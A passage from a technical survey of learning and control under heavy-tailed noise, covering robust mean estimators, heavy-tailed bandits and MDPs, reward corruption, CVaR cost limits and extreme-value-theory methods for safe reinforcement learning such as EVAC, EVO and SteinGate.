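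This formula fails when the variance is infinite. A finite quantile still exists for every probability above zero, but the designer must know the distribution or estimate the quantile from data.

### What a limited motor cannot do

The force available to the controller sets a limit that no planning method can remove. It is easiest to see in a system with one state variable:

$$x_{k+1} = ax_k + u_k + w_k, \qquad |u_k| \le 1$$

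Let the gusts be independent and unbounded, with mean zero and finite variance. If $|a| < 1$, the average of $x_k^2$ stays bounded even without control, because each gust's effect shrinks at every step.

If $a = 1$, as in the corridor, the long-run average of $x^2$ can stay bounded, but only if the third moment of the gusts is finite. After a gust of size $s$, the controller needs about $s$ steps to bring the drone back, and the squared distances over those steps add up to about $s^3/3$. For the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the third moment is infinite, so the mean-square distance slowly grows without limit under every control rule, even though the gusts have a variance of 1.

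This drone cannot have input-to-state stability either, since gusts of 1.1 that always push the same way carry it farther and farther away. Köhler and Zeilinger say they study systems that are stable without control because robust stability is in general impossible for other systems when inputs are bounded and disturbances are unbounded. A designer who can assume that gusts average to zero and have light enough tails can still bound the mean square when $a = 1$.

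If $a > 1$, no such assumption is enough. With $a = 1.1$, the outward drift exceeds the strongest correction once the drone is more than 10 from the centre. From 20 it moves to 21, 22.1 and then 23.3, even under full correction. Unbounded gusts eventually carry it past 10, and from there it may never return, so the mean square grows without limit. In systems with several state variables, the eigenvalues of $A$ take the place of $a$, and one eigenvalue of magnitude greater than 1 has the same effect if the gusts disturb the corresponding direction.

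The numerical example of Yan and colleagues is such a system. Without control, it multiplies deviations in one direction by 2.5 at each step. Their guarantee holds because they place no limit on the input. The moving mass in Hewing and colleagues' example has a repeated eigenvalue of 1, a borderline case that the one-variable argument does not settle.

How long an unstable machine with limited motor force can run depends on the tail of the disturbance distribution. With $a = 1.1$ and unit-variance gusts at 100 steps a second, a gust strong enough to carry the drone from the centre past 10 arrives about every 24 seconds under the Student-t distribution. Under the Gaussian, the probability of such a gust is about $10^{-23}$ per step.

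## Learning from rewards with heavy-tailed noise

An extreme reward can mislead a drone's controller about which action is best, though it does not push the drone off course as an extreme gust does. The controller estimates the value of an action by averaging the rewards that followed it, and one enormous reward can dominate that average. If the averaging is less sensitive to extreme rewards, the controller can still find the action with the best average reward, although that action may be dangerous. It needs more data to do this as the tail gets fatter.

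### Why exploration depends on averages

The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, a decision problem with a single state. In each round the learner picks one of $K$ actions, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and receives a random reward whose mean depends on the arm. Its regret over $n$ rounds is the expected reward it gives up by not always picking the best arm:

$$R_n = n\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mu_{I_t}\right]$$

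Here $\mu^*$ is the highest mean and $\mu_{I_t}$ is the mean of the arm picked in round $t$.

An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus, and picks the arm with the highest score. The bonus is an error bar, wide enough that the arm's true mean is probably no higher than the score. Arms with few trials have wide error bars, so the learner tries them again. A few unlucky rewards can make the learner abandon the best arm if the error bars are too narrow, but error bars that are too wide make it keep exploring for too long.

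Suppose the learner has $n$ independent rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a failure probability of $\delta$ is acceptable. For Gaussian rewards, an error bar of $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ is enough. Assuming only finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality gives an error bar of $\sigma/\sqrt{n\delta}$. At $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the Chebyshev error bar is about 23 times as wide as the Gaussian one.

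Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, explain that Chebyshev's bound is essentially the best possible for the sample mean. For example, suppose a reward is zero except that, with probability $10^{-8}$, it is 10,000 standard deviations above or below zero. In 10,000 samples, such an outlier appears with probability about $10^{-4}$ and moves the average by one standard deviation, which is the largest error Chebyshev's inequality allows at that probability.

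Most fat tails are less extreme than this. The average of 100 rewards from a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and unit variance differs from the true mean by more than 3.5 about once in a million trials. For Gaussian rewards with the same variance, that threshold is 0.49. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives an upper bound of 100. But a learner that knows only the variance has to allow for the worst case.

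A UCB rule also needs $\delta$ to shrink over time, because it uses new error bars in every round. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), who began this line of work with *Bandits with heavy tail*, set $\delta = 1/t^2$ in round $t$. Chebyshev's error bar for an arm with $s$ trials is then $\sigma t/\sqrt{s}$. Since $s$ cannot exceed $t$, the error bar is at least $\sigma\sqrt{t}$, so it grows even for an arm that the learner picks every time. By round 10,000 it is at least $100\sigma$, compared with $0.06\sigma$ for a Gaussian arm picked in every round. Zhuang and Sui (2021) point out in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that an algorithm with such error bars eventually explores at random.

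### Averages that resist outliers

The remedy is to replace the sample mean. Bubeck and colleagues use two simple alternatives.

The truncated mean counts a reward as zero if it is too large. It keeps the $t$-th reward only if its size is at most

$$B_t = \left(\frac{ut}{\ln(1/\delta)}\right)^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$$

where $u$ is an upper limit on the average of $|X|^{1+\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, which corresponds to finite variance, $u = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the cutoff is 0.33 for the first reward and 33 for the 10,000th. Discarding rewards above a cutoff $B$ changes the expected result by at most $u/B^{\varepsilon}$, because $|X| \le |X|^{1+\varepsilon}/B^{\varepsilon}$ whenever $|X| > B$. A higher cutoff therefore reduces this bias but lets in larger outliers. Raising the cutoff gradually makes both sources of error shrink as data accumulate.

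The median of means works as follows:

1. Divide the rewards into $k$ blocks of equal size.
2. Average the rewards within each block.
3. Take the median of the $k$ averages.

With 10,000 rewards and $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the standard choice $k = 8\ln(1/\delta)$, rounded up, gives 74 blocks of 135 rewards. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block's average is within $2\sigma/\sqrt{135} = 0.17\sigma$ of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further off than this only if at least 37 of the 74 averages are, and the expected number is at most 18.5. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of 37 or more is below $e^{-k/8}$, which is just under $10^{-4}$. The median is therefore within $0.17\sigma$ of the true mean with probability above 0.9999, although Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 3/4 for each block.

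| Estimator and what the learner knows | Guaranteed error, 10,000 rewards, $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|
| Sample mean, Gaussian rewards | 0.043 |
| Sample mean, variance only | 1.00 |
| Truncated mean, second moment at most 1 | 0.12 |
| Median of means, variance only | 0.17 |
| Lower limit for any estimator, variance only | 0.030 |

The truncated mean has a practical weakness because it truncates rewards based on their distance from zero. Adding 1,000 to every reward doesn't change which arm is best, but it can raise the second moment from about 1 to about a million, which widens the error bar a thousandfold. The median of means doesn't have this problem, but its number of blocks depends on $\delta$. Lugosi and Mendelson show that, with finite variance alone, no single estimator achieves Gaussian-like error at every confidence level. If the third moment is also finite, one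 number of blocks can work for a wide range of confidence levels.

The lower limit in the table comes from rare values. For example, two distributions might both give zero with probability $1-p$, and otherwise the first gives $+c$ and the second gives $-c$. Their means differ by $2pc$, but no estimator can distinguish them using a sample that contains only zeros.

### When the variance is infinite

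Both estimators still work if only the moment of order $1+\varepsilon$ is finite, for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The guaranteed error is then a constant times

$$u^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}\left(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$$

and no estimator can improve on this rate. For the median of means, $u$ can be the moment about the mean.

Bubeck and colleagues put these error bars into a UCB rule. Let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between the mean of arm $i$ and that of the best arm. With the truncated mean, each arm other than the best adds at most

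$$5\Delta_i + 8\,(4u/\Delta_i)^{1/\varepsilon}\ln n$$

to the regret over $n$ rounds.

For $\varepsilon = 1$, regret grows as $(\ln n)/\Delta_i$, the best possible order for bounded rewards. Finite variance is therefore enough to match that order, and lighter tails improve only the constants. For smaller $\varepsilon$, regret still grows only logarithmically with $n$, but small gaps increase it much more. With a gap of 0.1, the factor $(1/\Delta_i)^{1/\varepsilon}$ is 10 for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 10,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

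The logarithm appears because the gaps stay fixed while $n$ grows. If the gaps are the worst possible for each $n$, regret grows as $n^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

| Finite moment of order | Data needed to cut the error tenfold | Worst-case growth of regret | The same at a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times as much | $n^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | $n^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
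| 1.25 | 100,000 times | $n^{4/5}$ | 63,000 |
| 1.1 | $10^{11}$ times | $n^{10/11}$ | 285,000 |

Matching lower bounds show that no algorithm can do much better. Bubeck and colleagues prove them using two arms that usually give no reward. With a gap of 0.1 between the arms' mean rewards and $\varepsilon = 1$, the better arm gives a reward of 5 once in 25 rounds on average, and the other gives it once in 50. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the reward is 625, and the arms give it once in 3,125 and once in 6,250 rounds. The gap is the same, but the learner must wait far longer for the rewards that reveal it.

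These results cover daily stock returns, whose variance appears to be finite, but only one of the five blackout records described earlier. The fitted tails of the other four have an infinite mean, so a sample average has no finite value to converge to.

### Several states

In a Markov decision process with many states, the learner must estimate the transition probabilities as well as the rewards. UCRL2, a standard algorithm, puts error bars around every mean reward and transition probability. It finds the most favourable model within those error bars, follows that model's best policy for a while, then updates the error bars and repeats. Zhuang and Sui's version, Heavy-UCRL2, changes only the reward estimates, which it computes with a truncated mean or a median of means.

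With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps, its regret is at most of order

$$DS\sqrt{AT} + (SAT)^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$$

up to logarithmic factors and the scale of the rewards. The diameter $D$ is the expected time to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect, under the best policy for doing so. The first term is the cost of learning the transitions and the second the cost of learning the rewards. For bounded rewards, the transitions are the harder part, and many analyses simply treat the rewards as known. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1, the second term grows faster and eventually dominates.

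Zhuang and Sui also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order $(SA)^{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}T^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$ on some problem. Heavy-UCRL2 matches this bound in $T$ but not in the number of states and actions. Their second algorithm, a version of Q-learning that sets oversized rewards to zero and adds a bonus to compensate, matches the bound in all three, but it requires the largest possible mean reward as an input.

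In simulations, Zhuang and Sui drew rewards from distributions with a tail index of 1.1. On two small test problems, with 30 random seeds each, both new algorithms collected more reward than ordinary Q-learning and a method based on Gaussian rewards. The two comparison methods did better at first but soon settled on a poor policy.

The theory explains only part of this success. The researchers set $\varepsilon = 0.05$ in the algorithms. At that value, cutting the guaranteed error tenfold takes $10^{21}$ times as much data. They also multiplied the error bars by a factor tuned between 0.01 and 1, which is standard practice, but the proofs do not cover error bars narrowed this way.

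### Clipped value updates

Many programs learn a value for each state by small corrections, without storing past rewards. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, the program predicts the discounted future reward from state $x$ as $V(x) = \langle\theta,\phi(x)\rangle$, a weighted sum of features $\phi(x)$ with adjustable weights $\theta$. After a reward $r$ and a move to state $x'$, it calculates

$$g = \left(r + \gamma V(x') - V(x)\right)\phi(x)$$

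and adds a small multiple of $g$ to $\theta$. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate of the value and the old one. An enormous reward produces an enormous correction, which can undo the work of thousands of earlier steps.

Cayci and Eryilmaz (2023), in *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested standard TD learning on a randomly generated system with 64 states and Pareto noise with a tail index of 1.4. The error did not die away and sometimes grew, even with a small learning rate, averaging over steps and a limit on the size of the weights.

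Their version skips any correction whose size exceeds $b_t = (ut)^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$, where $u$ is now an upper bound on the moment of the correction. This threshold rises with $t$, so the bias from skipping corrections fades, whereas a fixed threshold would leave a permanent bias. With the same rewards and learning rate, the modified version converged.

For independently sampled states, the expected squared error after $T$ steps is at most

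$$\frac{6\rho\, u^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}}{(1-\gamma)\,T^{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}}$$

where $\rho$ limits the size of the weights. For noise with an index of 1.4, $\varepsilon$ can be anything below 0.4, so halving this bound takes at least 11 times as many steps. If no feature is redundant, the error falls at the faster rate $T^{-\varepsilon}$, and about six times as many steps are enough. The proof assumes that mean rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that some choice of weights gives the correct values. If none does, an additional error remains.

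Cayci and Eryilmaz then use these value estimates to improve a policy. Their method needs on the order of $\eta^{-4-2/\varepsilon}$ samples to reach a final error of $\eta$. Halving the error takes 64 times as many samples when the variance is finite, and 512 times as many when $\varepsilon = 0.4$.

### Learning from a fixed log

Sometimes a program must learn only from records of past decisions, without trying anything new. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) applies the median of means to this case. The method splits the recorded runs into $K$ parts and uses an existing algorithm on each part to estimate the value of every action in every state. It then takes the median of the $K$ estimates for each state and action.

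The spread of the estimates also indicates how uncertain they are. A cautious learner can use a low quantile instead of the median to avoid preferring an action merely because a few lucky records make it look good. Zhu and colleagues report value estimates 1.5 to 30 times as accurate as those of the unmodified algorithms on simulated tasks with heavy-tailed rewards. The learned policies also scored about 1.3 to 3 times as high as those of the unmodified algorithms on several standard benchmarks.

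### Losses that an adversary can change

The regret bounds so far assume that each action's reward distribution stays the same. In an adversarial problem, the distributions can change from one episode to the next in response to what the learner has done. Algorithms built for this case are usually too cautious when the distributions are fixed. A "best-of-both-worlds" algorithm performs well in either case and doesn't need the case to be specified in advance.

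Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes*, give what they believe are the first such algorithms for heavy-tailed losses in problems with several states. The algorithms' regret over $T$ episodes grows as follows, omitting factors that depend on the size of the problem and, in the adversarial column, some logarithms.

| | Adversarial losses | Fixed loss distributions |
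|---|---|---|
| Known transition probabilities | $T^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$ | $\log T$ |
| Unknown transition probabilities | $T^{1/(1+\varepsilon)} + \sqrt{T}$ | $(\log T)^2$ |

The adversarial rates match known lower bounds in their dependence on $T$. For fixed distributions, the constant again grows as $(1/\Delta)^{1/\varepsilon}$ for small gaps.

Like the truncated mean, the algorithms ignore losses above a cutoff. The learner observes losses only for the states and actions it visits, so it divides each observed loss by the probability of the visit to make up for the times it did not observe that loss. Because this magnifies losses for rarely visited states and actions, the cutoff is lower for them. The algorithms use a bonus to compensate for the ignored losses.

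The adversary still cannot change the transition probabilities, and in every episode each loss distribution must satisfy $\mathbb{E}\left[|\ell|^{1+\varepsilon}\right] \le \sigma^{1+\varepsilon}$. If the learner does not know the transition probabilities, each loss distribution must also have a non-negative mean when all losses larger than $M$ are set to zero, for every value of $M$. Non-negative losses always meet this condition. The theorems cover only problems with finite numbers of states and actions. Chen and colleagues leave larger problems, where the learner must generalise between states, to future work.

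### What the learner must know in advance

These algorithms, like most of the others, take $\varepsilon$ and $\sigma$ as inputs. The median of means is a partial exception, because a learner can calculate the estimate without either number but needs both for the error bar. *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2024) notes that both are typically unknown in practice. The methods therefore replace a limit on the largest reward with a limit on a moment, which may be just as hard to justify.

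A simple example shows why this knowledge matters. Suppose one arm always pays 0.5, and another has paid nothing in 100 trials. The second arm might pay 10,000 with probability 1 in 10,000, which would give it a mean of 1, and 100 trials would miss that payoff 99% of the time. A learner that knows the second moment is at most 1 can rule this out, because such an arm would have a second moment of 10,000. Without such a limit, a learner that drops the second arm early does well only if the arm is worthless. Zhuang and Sui think that, without further assumptions, a learner probably has to know $\varepsilon$.

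One such assumption is truncated non-negativity. For every level $M$, the part of the best arm's loss that comes from values larger than $M$ in absolute value must average zero or more. This rules out cases like the example, where the best arm is best because of rare, very large rewards. Under this assumption, ignoring extreme values never makes the best arm look worse than it is.

Zhao, Ito and Li (2025), in *Heavy-tailed Linear Bandits*, compare what researchers have proved under the truncated non-negativity assumption. *$(\epsilon, u)$-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2023) presents AdaR-UCB, which is given neither $\varepsilon$ nor the size of the moment. Its regret still has nearly the same order as if it were given both, provided the reward distributions are fixed. uniINF (2025) extends this to adversarial losses, with regret slightly above the best possible. Zhao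 and colleagues' own bandit algorithm does not need truncated non-negativity, but it uses $\varepsilon$ in its calculations. They also cite the objection that truncated non-negativity is hard to verify in practice.

Another possible assumption is that rewards are symmetric about their mean. The mean is then also the median, and a learner can compute a confidence interval for the median without knowing any moments. For example, the median lies outside the range of 20 independent samples with probability at most two in a million. But the assumption fails for a loss that is usually zero and occasionally enormous.

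Another approach, in *Bandit algorithms* (2020), accepts more than logarithmic regret in return for statistical robustness. If the number of times a learner tries each arm grows faster than any multiple of the logarithm of the number of rounds, the learner will eventually overcome a wrong assumption about the tail, but we cannot tell when without knowing the tail.

### Low regret does not mean safety

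Regret compares average rewards, so low regret, like a limit on average damage, still allows rare disasters. Suppose one action always gives a reward of $-2$, while another gives $-10^6$ with probability $10^{-6}$ and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average reward, $-1$, so a learner that minimises regret should settle on it. Over a million uses, the probability of at least one disaster is then about 63%. If the designer considers that unacceptable, the objective has to change, for example to a measure of tail risk such as CVaR, because a better estimate of the mean would still favour the second action.

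The learner is also unlikely to notice the danger. About 99% of samples of 10,000 uses do not contain the disaster. If it does occur once, the truncated mean replaces it with zero, because the cutoff is at most about 33,000 at that point. The median of means confines it to one block out of 74, so it has almost no effect on the estimate.

These results are consistent with the theorems. The cost has a standard deviation of 1,000, so at $\delta = 10^{-4}$, 10,000 samples guarantee only that the median of means is within about 172 of the true mean. Reducing that guaranteed error to 1 takes about 295 million samples, which would contain about 295 disasters. The general lower limit implies that any estimator with such a guarantee needs at least 9.2 million samples, which would contain about nine disasters. A program that can learn about a rare disaster only by experiencing it therefore cannot learn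 to avoid it safely.

The low quantile that Zhu and colleagues suggest as a cautious estimate has the same weakness. They describe it as a natural lower confidence bound when the estimate from each part of the data is unbiased. The estimates in this example are unbiased, but 99% of the time every part of a log with 10,000 uses shows a cost of zero, so the quantile is also zero even though the action's true value is −1.

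Exploration adds to the risk, since a UCB rule selects some actions because little is known about them. To distinguish two arms with a gap of $\Delta$, a learner must try the worse one on the order of $\Delta^{-(1+\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}\ln n$ times. For a gap of 0.1, the factor multiplying the logarithm rises from 100 to 1,000 as $\varepsilon$ falls from 1 to 0.5. A designer therefore needs a separate safeguard during learning, such as the robust shield described earlier, which limits the probability of breaking a safety rule whatever the rewards are.

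### Corruption of a limited share of the data

In another version of the problem, a faulty sensor or a hostile user may replace a small share of the rewards with numbers of any size. No moment of the corrupted data is then bounded, so researchers instead assume a limit on the share of corrupted rewards.

A single corrupted reward can move the sample mean to any value, but it can affect only one block in the median of means. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 rewards are corrupted and the learner uses 400 blocks of 25. Without corruption, each block's average would be within $0.57\sigma$ of the true mean with probability at least 7/8. The median can be further off than that only if at least 200 block averages are. Corruption can account for at most 100 of these, so at least 100 others must be off by chance, which has a probability below four in a million.

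More data does not reduce this error to zero, just as it does not remove systematic error from a learned reward. If 1% of the rewards are corrupted, there are always enough corrupted rewards to spoil large blocks. Smaller blocks limit the damage, but their averages are noisier.

Every estimator faces a similar limit. Suppose a reward reads zero 99% of the time and $10\sigma$ the rest. The large readings may be genuine, which makes the mean $0.1\sigma$, or they may be corrupted readings of a reward that is always zero. The data look identical in both cases, so no estimator can guarantee an error below $0.05\sigma$. If a share $q$ of the readings is corrupted, the same argument gives a minimum error of $\sigma\sqrt{q}/2$.

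In a bandit problem, corruption can permanently hide a small gap between the arms' mean rewards. If one arm's large readings are genuine and another's are corrupted, the learner cannot tell which arm is better, and its regret may grow in proportion to the number of rounds. For larger gaps, a UCB rule can still come close to the best possible regret by using Huber's estimator, which limits how much any single reward can affect the estimated mean.

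Chen and colleagues' regret bounds allow an adversary to tamper with otherwise fixed loss distributions, and the extra regret depends on the total amount of tampering. One huge change can use up a limit on that total, whereas a limit on the share of corrupted readings counts it as a single bad reading.

The same ambiguity affects safety when the readings are costs. A large reading in 1% of cases may come from a faulty sensor or from real damage. A learner that discards such readings is right to do so if the sensor is faulty, but doing so is dangerous if the damage is real. An operator needs evidence from outside the reward data, such as a second sensor or an inspection of the machine, to tell which it is.

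## Limiting rare, very large costs

If the large readings come from real damage, a limit on average cost gives little protection against them. Most safe reinforcement learning still uses such a limit. The learner maximises its reward subject to $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$, where $C$ is the total cost of a run and $d$ is the limit.

A limit $d$ on expected cost can hide rare disasters. With $d = 25$, for example, it allows a policy that has zero cost in 99% of runs and a cost of 2,400 in the rest, because the average is only 24. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "expectation myopia".

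### Value at risk and CVaR

For a small fraction $\beta$, the value at risk $\mathrm{VaR}_\beta$ is the smallest level that the cost exceeds with probability at most $\beta$. CVaR averages the value at risk over the whole of the worst fraction:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^\beta \mathrm{VaR}_s\,ds$$

People also label these quantities by $1-\beta$, so a "99.9% CVaR" is the average over the worst 0.1% of runs.

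The policy with the rare cost of 2,400 has a value at risk of zero for the worst 5%, and this would still be zero if the rare cost were a million. Its CVaR is $0.01 \times 2{,}400 / 0.05 = 480$, so a CVaR limit of 25 rules the policy out.

A CVaR limit restricts both how often large costs occur and how large they are. If costs are never negative and $\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta \le d$, then for any $r$ above $d$

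$$P(C \ge r) \le \frac{\beta d}{r}$$

With $\beta = 5\%$ and $d = 25$, a cost of 2,400 or more can occur in at most one run in 1,920. Applying the same limit to the average cost would allow a cost that large in up to one run in 96.

To put CVaR in its constraint, a learner can use an equivalent formula:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta = \min_u \left\{u + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(C-u,\,0)\right]\right\}$$

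This turns CVaR into an ordinary average, with one extra number $u$ to adjust. The learner includes the cost so far in the state, because the best action may depend on how much of the allowance is left. It then increases a penalty whenever the estimated CVaR exceeds $d$.

### The effect of the tail index

For a Pareto tail with index $\alpha$, $\mathrm{VaR}_\beta$ is proportional to $\beta^{-1/\alpha}$. Averaging this over the worst fraction gives

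$$\frac{\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta}{\mathrm{VaR}_\beta} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}$$

The ratio does not depend on $\beta$. For lighter tails it falls towards 1 as $\beta$ shrinks.

| Worst fraction | Gaussian | Exponential | Pareto, index 3 | Pareto, index 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.5 | 3 |
| One in a million | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.5 | 3 |

If costs are Gaussian, a designer who knows the value at risk almost knows the CVaR. The designer also needs the tail index when costs are fat-tailed, and small errors in that index can change the CVaR substantially. The blackout costs of Utility 5 had an estimated index between 1.3 and 1.6, so their CVaR could be anywhere from 2.7 to 4.3 times the value at risk.

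As the index falls to 1, the ratio becomes infinite, and CVaR can no longer rank policies. A policy that risks such a cost once a day and one that risks it once a century both have an infinite CVaR, although their values at risk differ greatly.

### Few runs reach the far tail

A learner that estimates the 99.9% CVaR from 1,000 runs has, on average, one run from the worst 0.1% of outcomes, and a 37% chance of having none. Learners often update the policy after far fewer runs. Chemingui and colleagues use 16 per update in some tasks, so a run from the worst 0.1% appears about once every 62 updates.

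Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, uses the moderately large costs to estimate the very large ones. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a high threshold $u$, such as the cost that 5% of runs exceed.
2. Subtract $u$ from every cost above it, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to these excesses:

$$P(C-u>y \mid C>u) \approx \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

3. Use the fitted curve to extrapolate to the rarer costs. If a share $\zeta$ of runs exceeds $u$, then for $\beta < \zeta$

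$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1+\frac{(\zeta/\beta)^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right]$$

$\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. For a fat tail, $\xi = 1/\alpha$. Exponential and Gaussian tails have $\xi = 0$, where the formulas take their limiting values, and a negative $\xi$ means that costs have a maximum. The CVaR formula requires $\xi < 1$, which is again the condition for a finite mean. A 1970s theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan justifies the second step by showing that, for most standard distributions, the excesses approach this form as the threshold rises.

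Suppose costs follow a Pareto distribution with index 3 and minimum 1, and the learner has 10,000 runs. About 500 runs exceed the 5% threshold of 2.71. With the correct values $\xi = 1/3$ and $\sigma = 0.905$, the formula gives the exact 99.9% CVaR of 15. The next table shows typical errors when the learner estimates $\xi$ and $\sigma$ by maximum likelihood.

| CVaR level | True value | Runs that far out | Standard error, averaging those runs | Standard error, fitted tail |
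|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 15 | 10 | 21% | 15% |
| 99.99% | 32 | 1 | no usable estimate | 26% |

These are large-sample approximations for a tail that fits the formula perfectly. The improvement at 99.9% is modest. The method is most useful further into the tail, where direct averaging cannot give an estimate, but there the method's estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the tail.

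### Extreme value theory in reinforcement learning

*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) presents an algorithm that adjusts a policy in steps to lower its estimated CVaR. To find the direction of each step, the algorithm changes one policy parameter at a time and re-estimates the tail, so a neural network with 10,000 parameters would need 10,000 extra estimates per step.

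Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, instead differentiate the fitted CVaR formula, which gives the slope for every parameter at once. They trained networks to hedge a financial contract by trading to offset its losses. In normal markets these networks behaved much like networks trained on the directly averaged CVaR, but they lost less in extreme scenarios at every training sample size tested.

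Their estimator has a built-in limit. From the mean $\bar Y$ and variance $S^2$ of the excesses, it computes

$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\bar Y^2}{S^2}\right)$$

The estimate of $\xi$ is always below 1/2, so the estimated tail index is above 2 and the estimated ratio of CVaR to value at risk far in the tail is below 2. Pérez Mendoza and Godin state the condition $\xi < 1/2$. For costs with a tail index of 1.5, where the true ratio is 3, the method would underestimate the far tail however many runs it had.

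*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to the critic, a network that predicts the distribution of future reward after each action. Its method, EVAC, replaces the worst 4% of the predicted distribution with a generalized Pareto tail whose shape and scale depend on the state and action. The policy then minimizes the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

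The tests used three simulated walking or running robots and a robot that had to reach a goal past hazards. A robot that exceeded a speed or angle limit, or entered a hazard, received a penalty only 3% or 5% of the time. The tests compared the method with three risk-averse learners that lacked the fitted tail.

| Task | Failure rate with EVAC | Failure rate with the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 2.9% | 17–41% |
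| Hopper, angle limit | 3.7% | 11–56% |
| Walker2d, angle limit | 3.0% | 15–20% |
| One large hazard | 0.0% | 11–18% |
| Several small hazards | 2.6% | 13–22% |

These are averages over five trained agents. On Walker2d, EVAC failed least often but had the largest average overshoot, 0.41 compared with 0.17 to 0.21 for the others. The penalties were rare but not fat-tailed. In the robot tasks, each was at most 50, so with a discount of 0.99 their total could not exceed 5,000.

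The theory accompanying EVAC overstates the benefit. It compares the variance of two estimates of a high quantile, one using the whole distribution and one using only the tail above a known threshold. For the 99th percentile and a threshold at the 96th, the formulas imply a 33-fold reduction in variance. But they assume both estimates use the same number of samples, when only 4% of samples lie above the threshold. Counting only those samples for the tail estimate cuts the reduction to 1.3-fold, before accounting for error in estimating the threshold. EVAC also fits its tail to quantiles the critic has learned, so it cannot supply information about a kind of accident absent from the critic's training data.

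Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a fitted tail to add a safety margin. Their algorithm, EVO, requires

$$\mathbb{E}[C] + q \le d$$

where $q$ is a quantile of the generalized Pareto distribution fitted to costs above the average. EVO also replays its most extreme experiences more often during training.

Gao and colleagues prove that if $q$ is large enough to cover the error of one policy update, the updated policy's expected cost stays within the limit $d$. Individual runs may still exceed $d$ despite this "zero-violation" guarantee. The update error depends on the largest average cost advantage in any state, which must be finite. Without a bound on costs, moving a probability of 0.001 to an outcome that costs a million raises the average by 1,000.

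In simulated navigation and speed-limit tasks with $d = 25$, six random seeds and 10 million training steps, EVO's average cost quickly fell below the limit and stayed there. Gao and colleagues report rewards comparable to those of constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard method that limits average cost. Chemingui and colleagues later ran EVO on similar tasks and also found it safe, but on one navigation task it earned a reward of 3.7, compared with 19.2 for CPO. They had to choose several settings because the published code didn't document them, which may explain part of the difference.

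### Thresholds, dependence and changing policies

Setting the threshold too low includes ordinary costs that do not follow the limiting shape, but setting it too high leaves few excesses to fit. EVO sets its threshold at the average cost, which is often near the middle of the distribution. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme and normal costs differ little, and suggest stretching the data before fitting.

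Davar and colleagues reply with an automatic procedure that tests a series of thresholds. Pérez Mendoza and Godin use the directly averaged CVaR if no threshold passes. They note that passing the test does not show that the tail has exactly the assumed form. With few runs, the test also has little power to detect a different form. Gao and colleagues fit tails to 20 samples when comparing their method with others, and to as few as 10 in a separate test. If the true tail index is 3, 20 excesses give a 95% interval for $\xi$ of about −0.25 to 0.92. Values in that range can imply a cost with a maximum or one whose mean is barely finite.

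The limit theorem also assumes independent observations, but steps within a run are not independent, since a car that is skidding now will probably still be skidding a moment later. Using the total cost of each independent run avoids this problem, but a run of 1,000 steps then gives only one observation.

Each policy update also changes the distribution. Davar and colleagues, and Pérez Mendoza and Godin, fit the tail again from new runs after every update, which is sound but requires many runs. EVO needs fewer because it reuses old runs, multiplying each cost by the ratio of the action's probabilities under the new and old policies. This correction gives the right average but the wrong tail. For example, if a crash that costs 100 becomes half as likely, the correction records a cost of 50 instead of a cost of 100 that occurs half as often.

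### SteinGate

SteinGate, a method by Chemingui and colleagues, compares the costs of recent runs with a reference distribution that describes acceptable behaviour, without fitting a model to the tail of the costs. If the two are close enough, the learner seeks reward. Otherwise it works only to reduce cost.

SteinGate first divides each run's cost by the limit and cuts the result off at 1:

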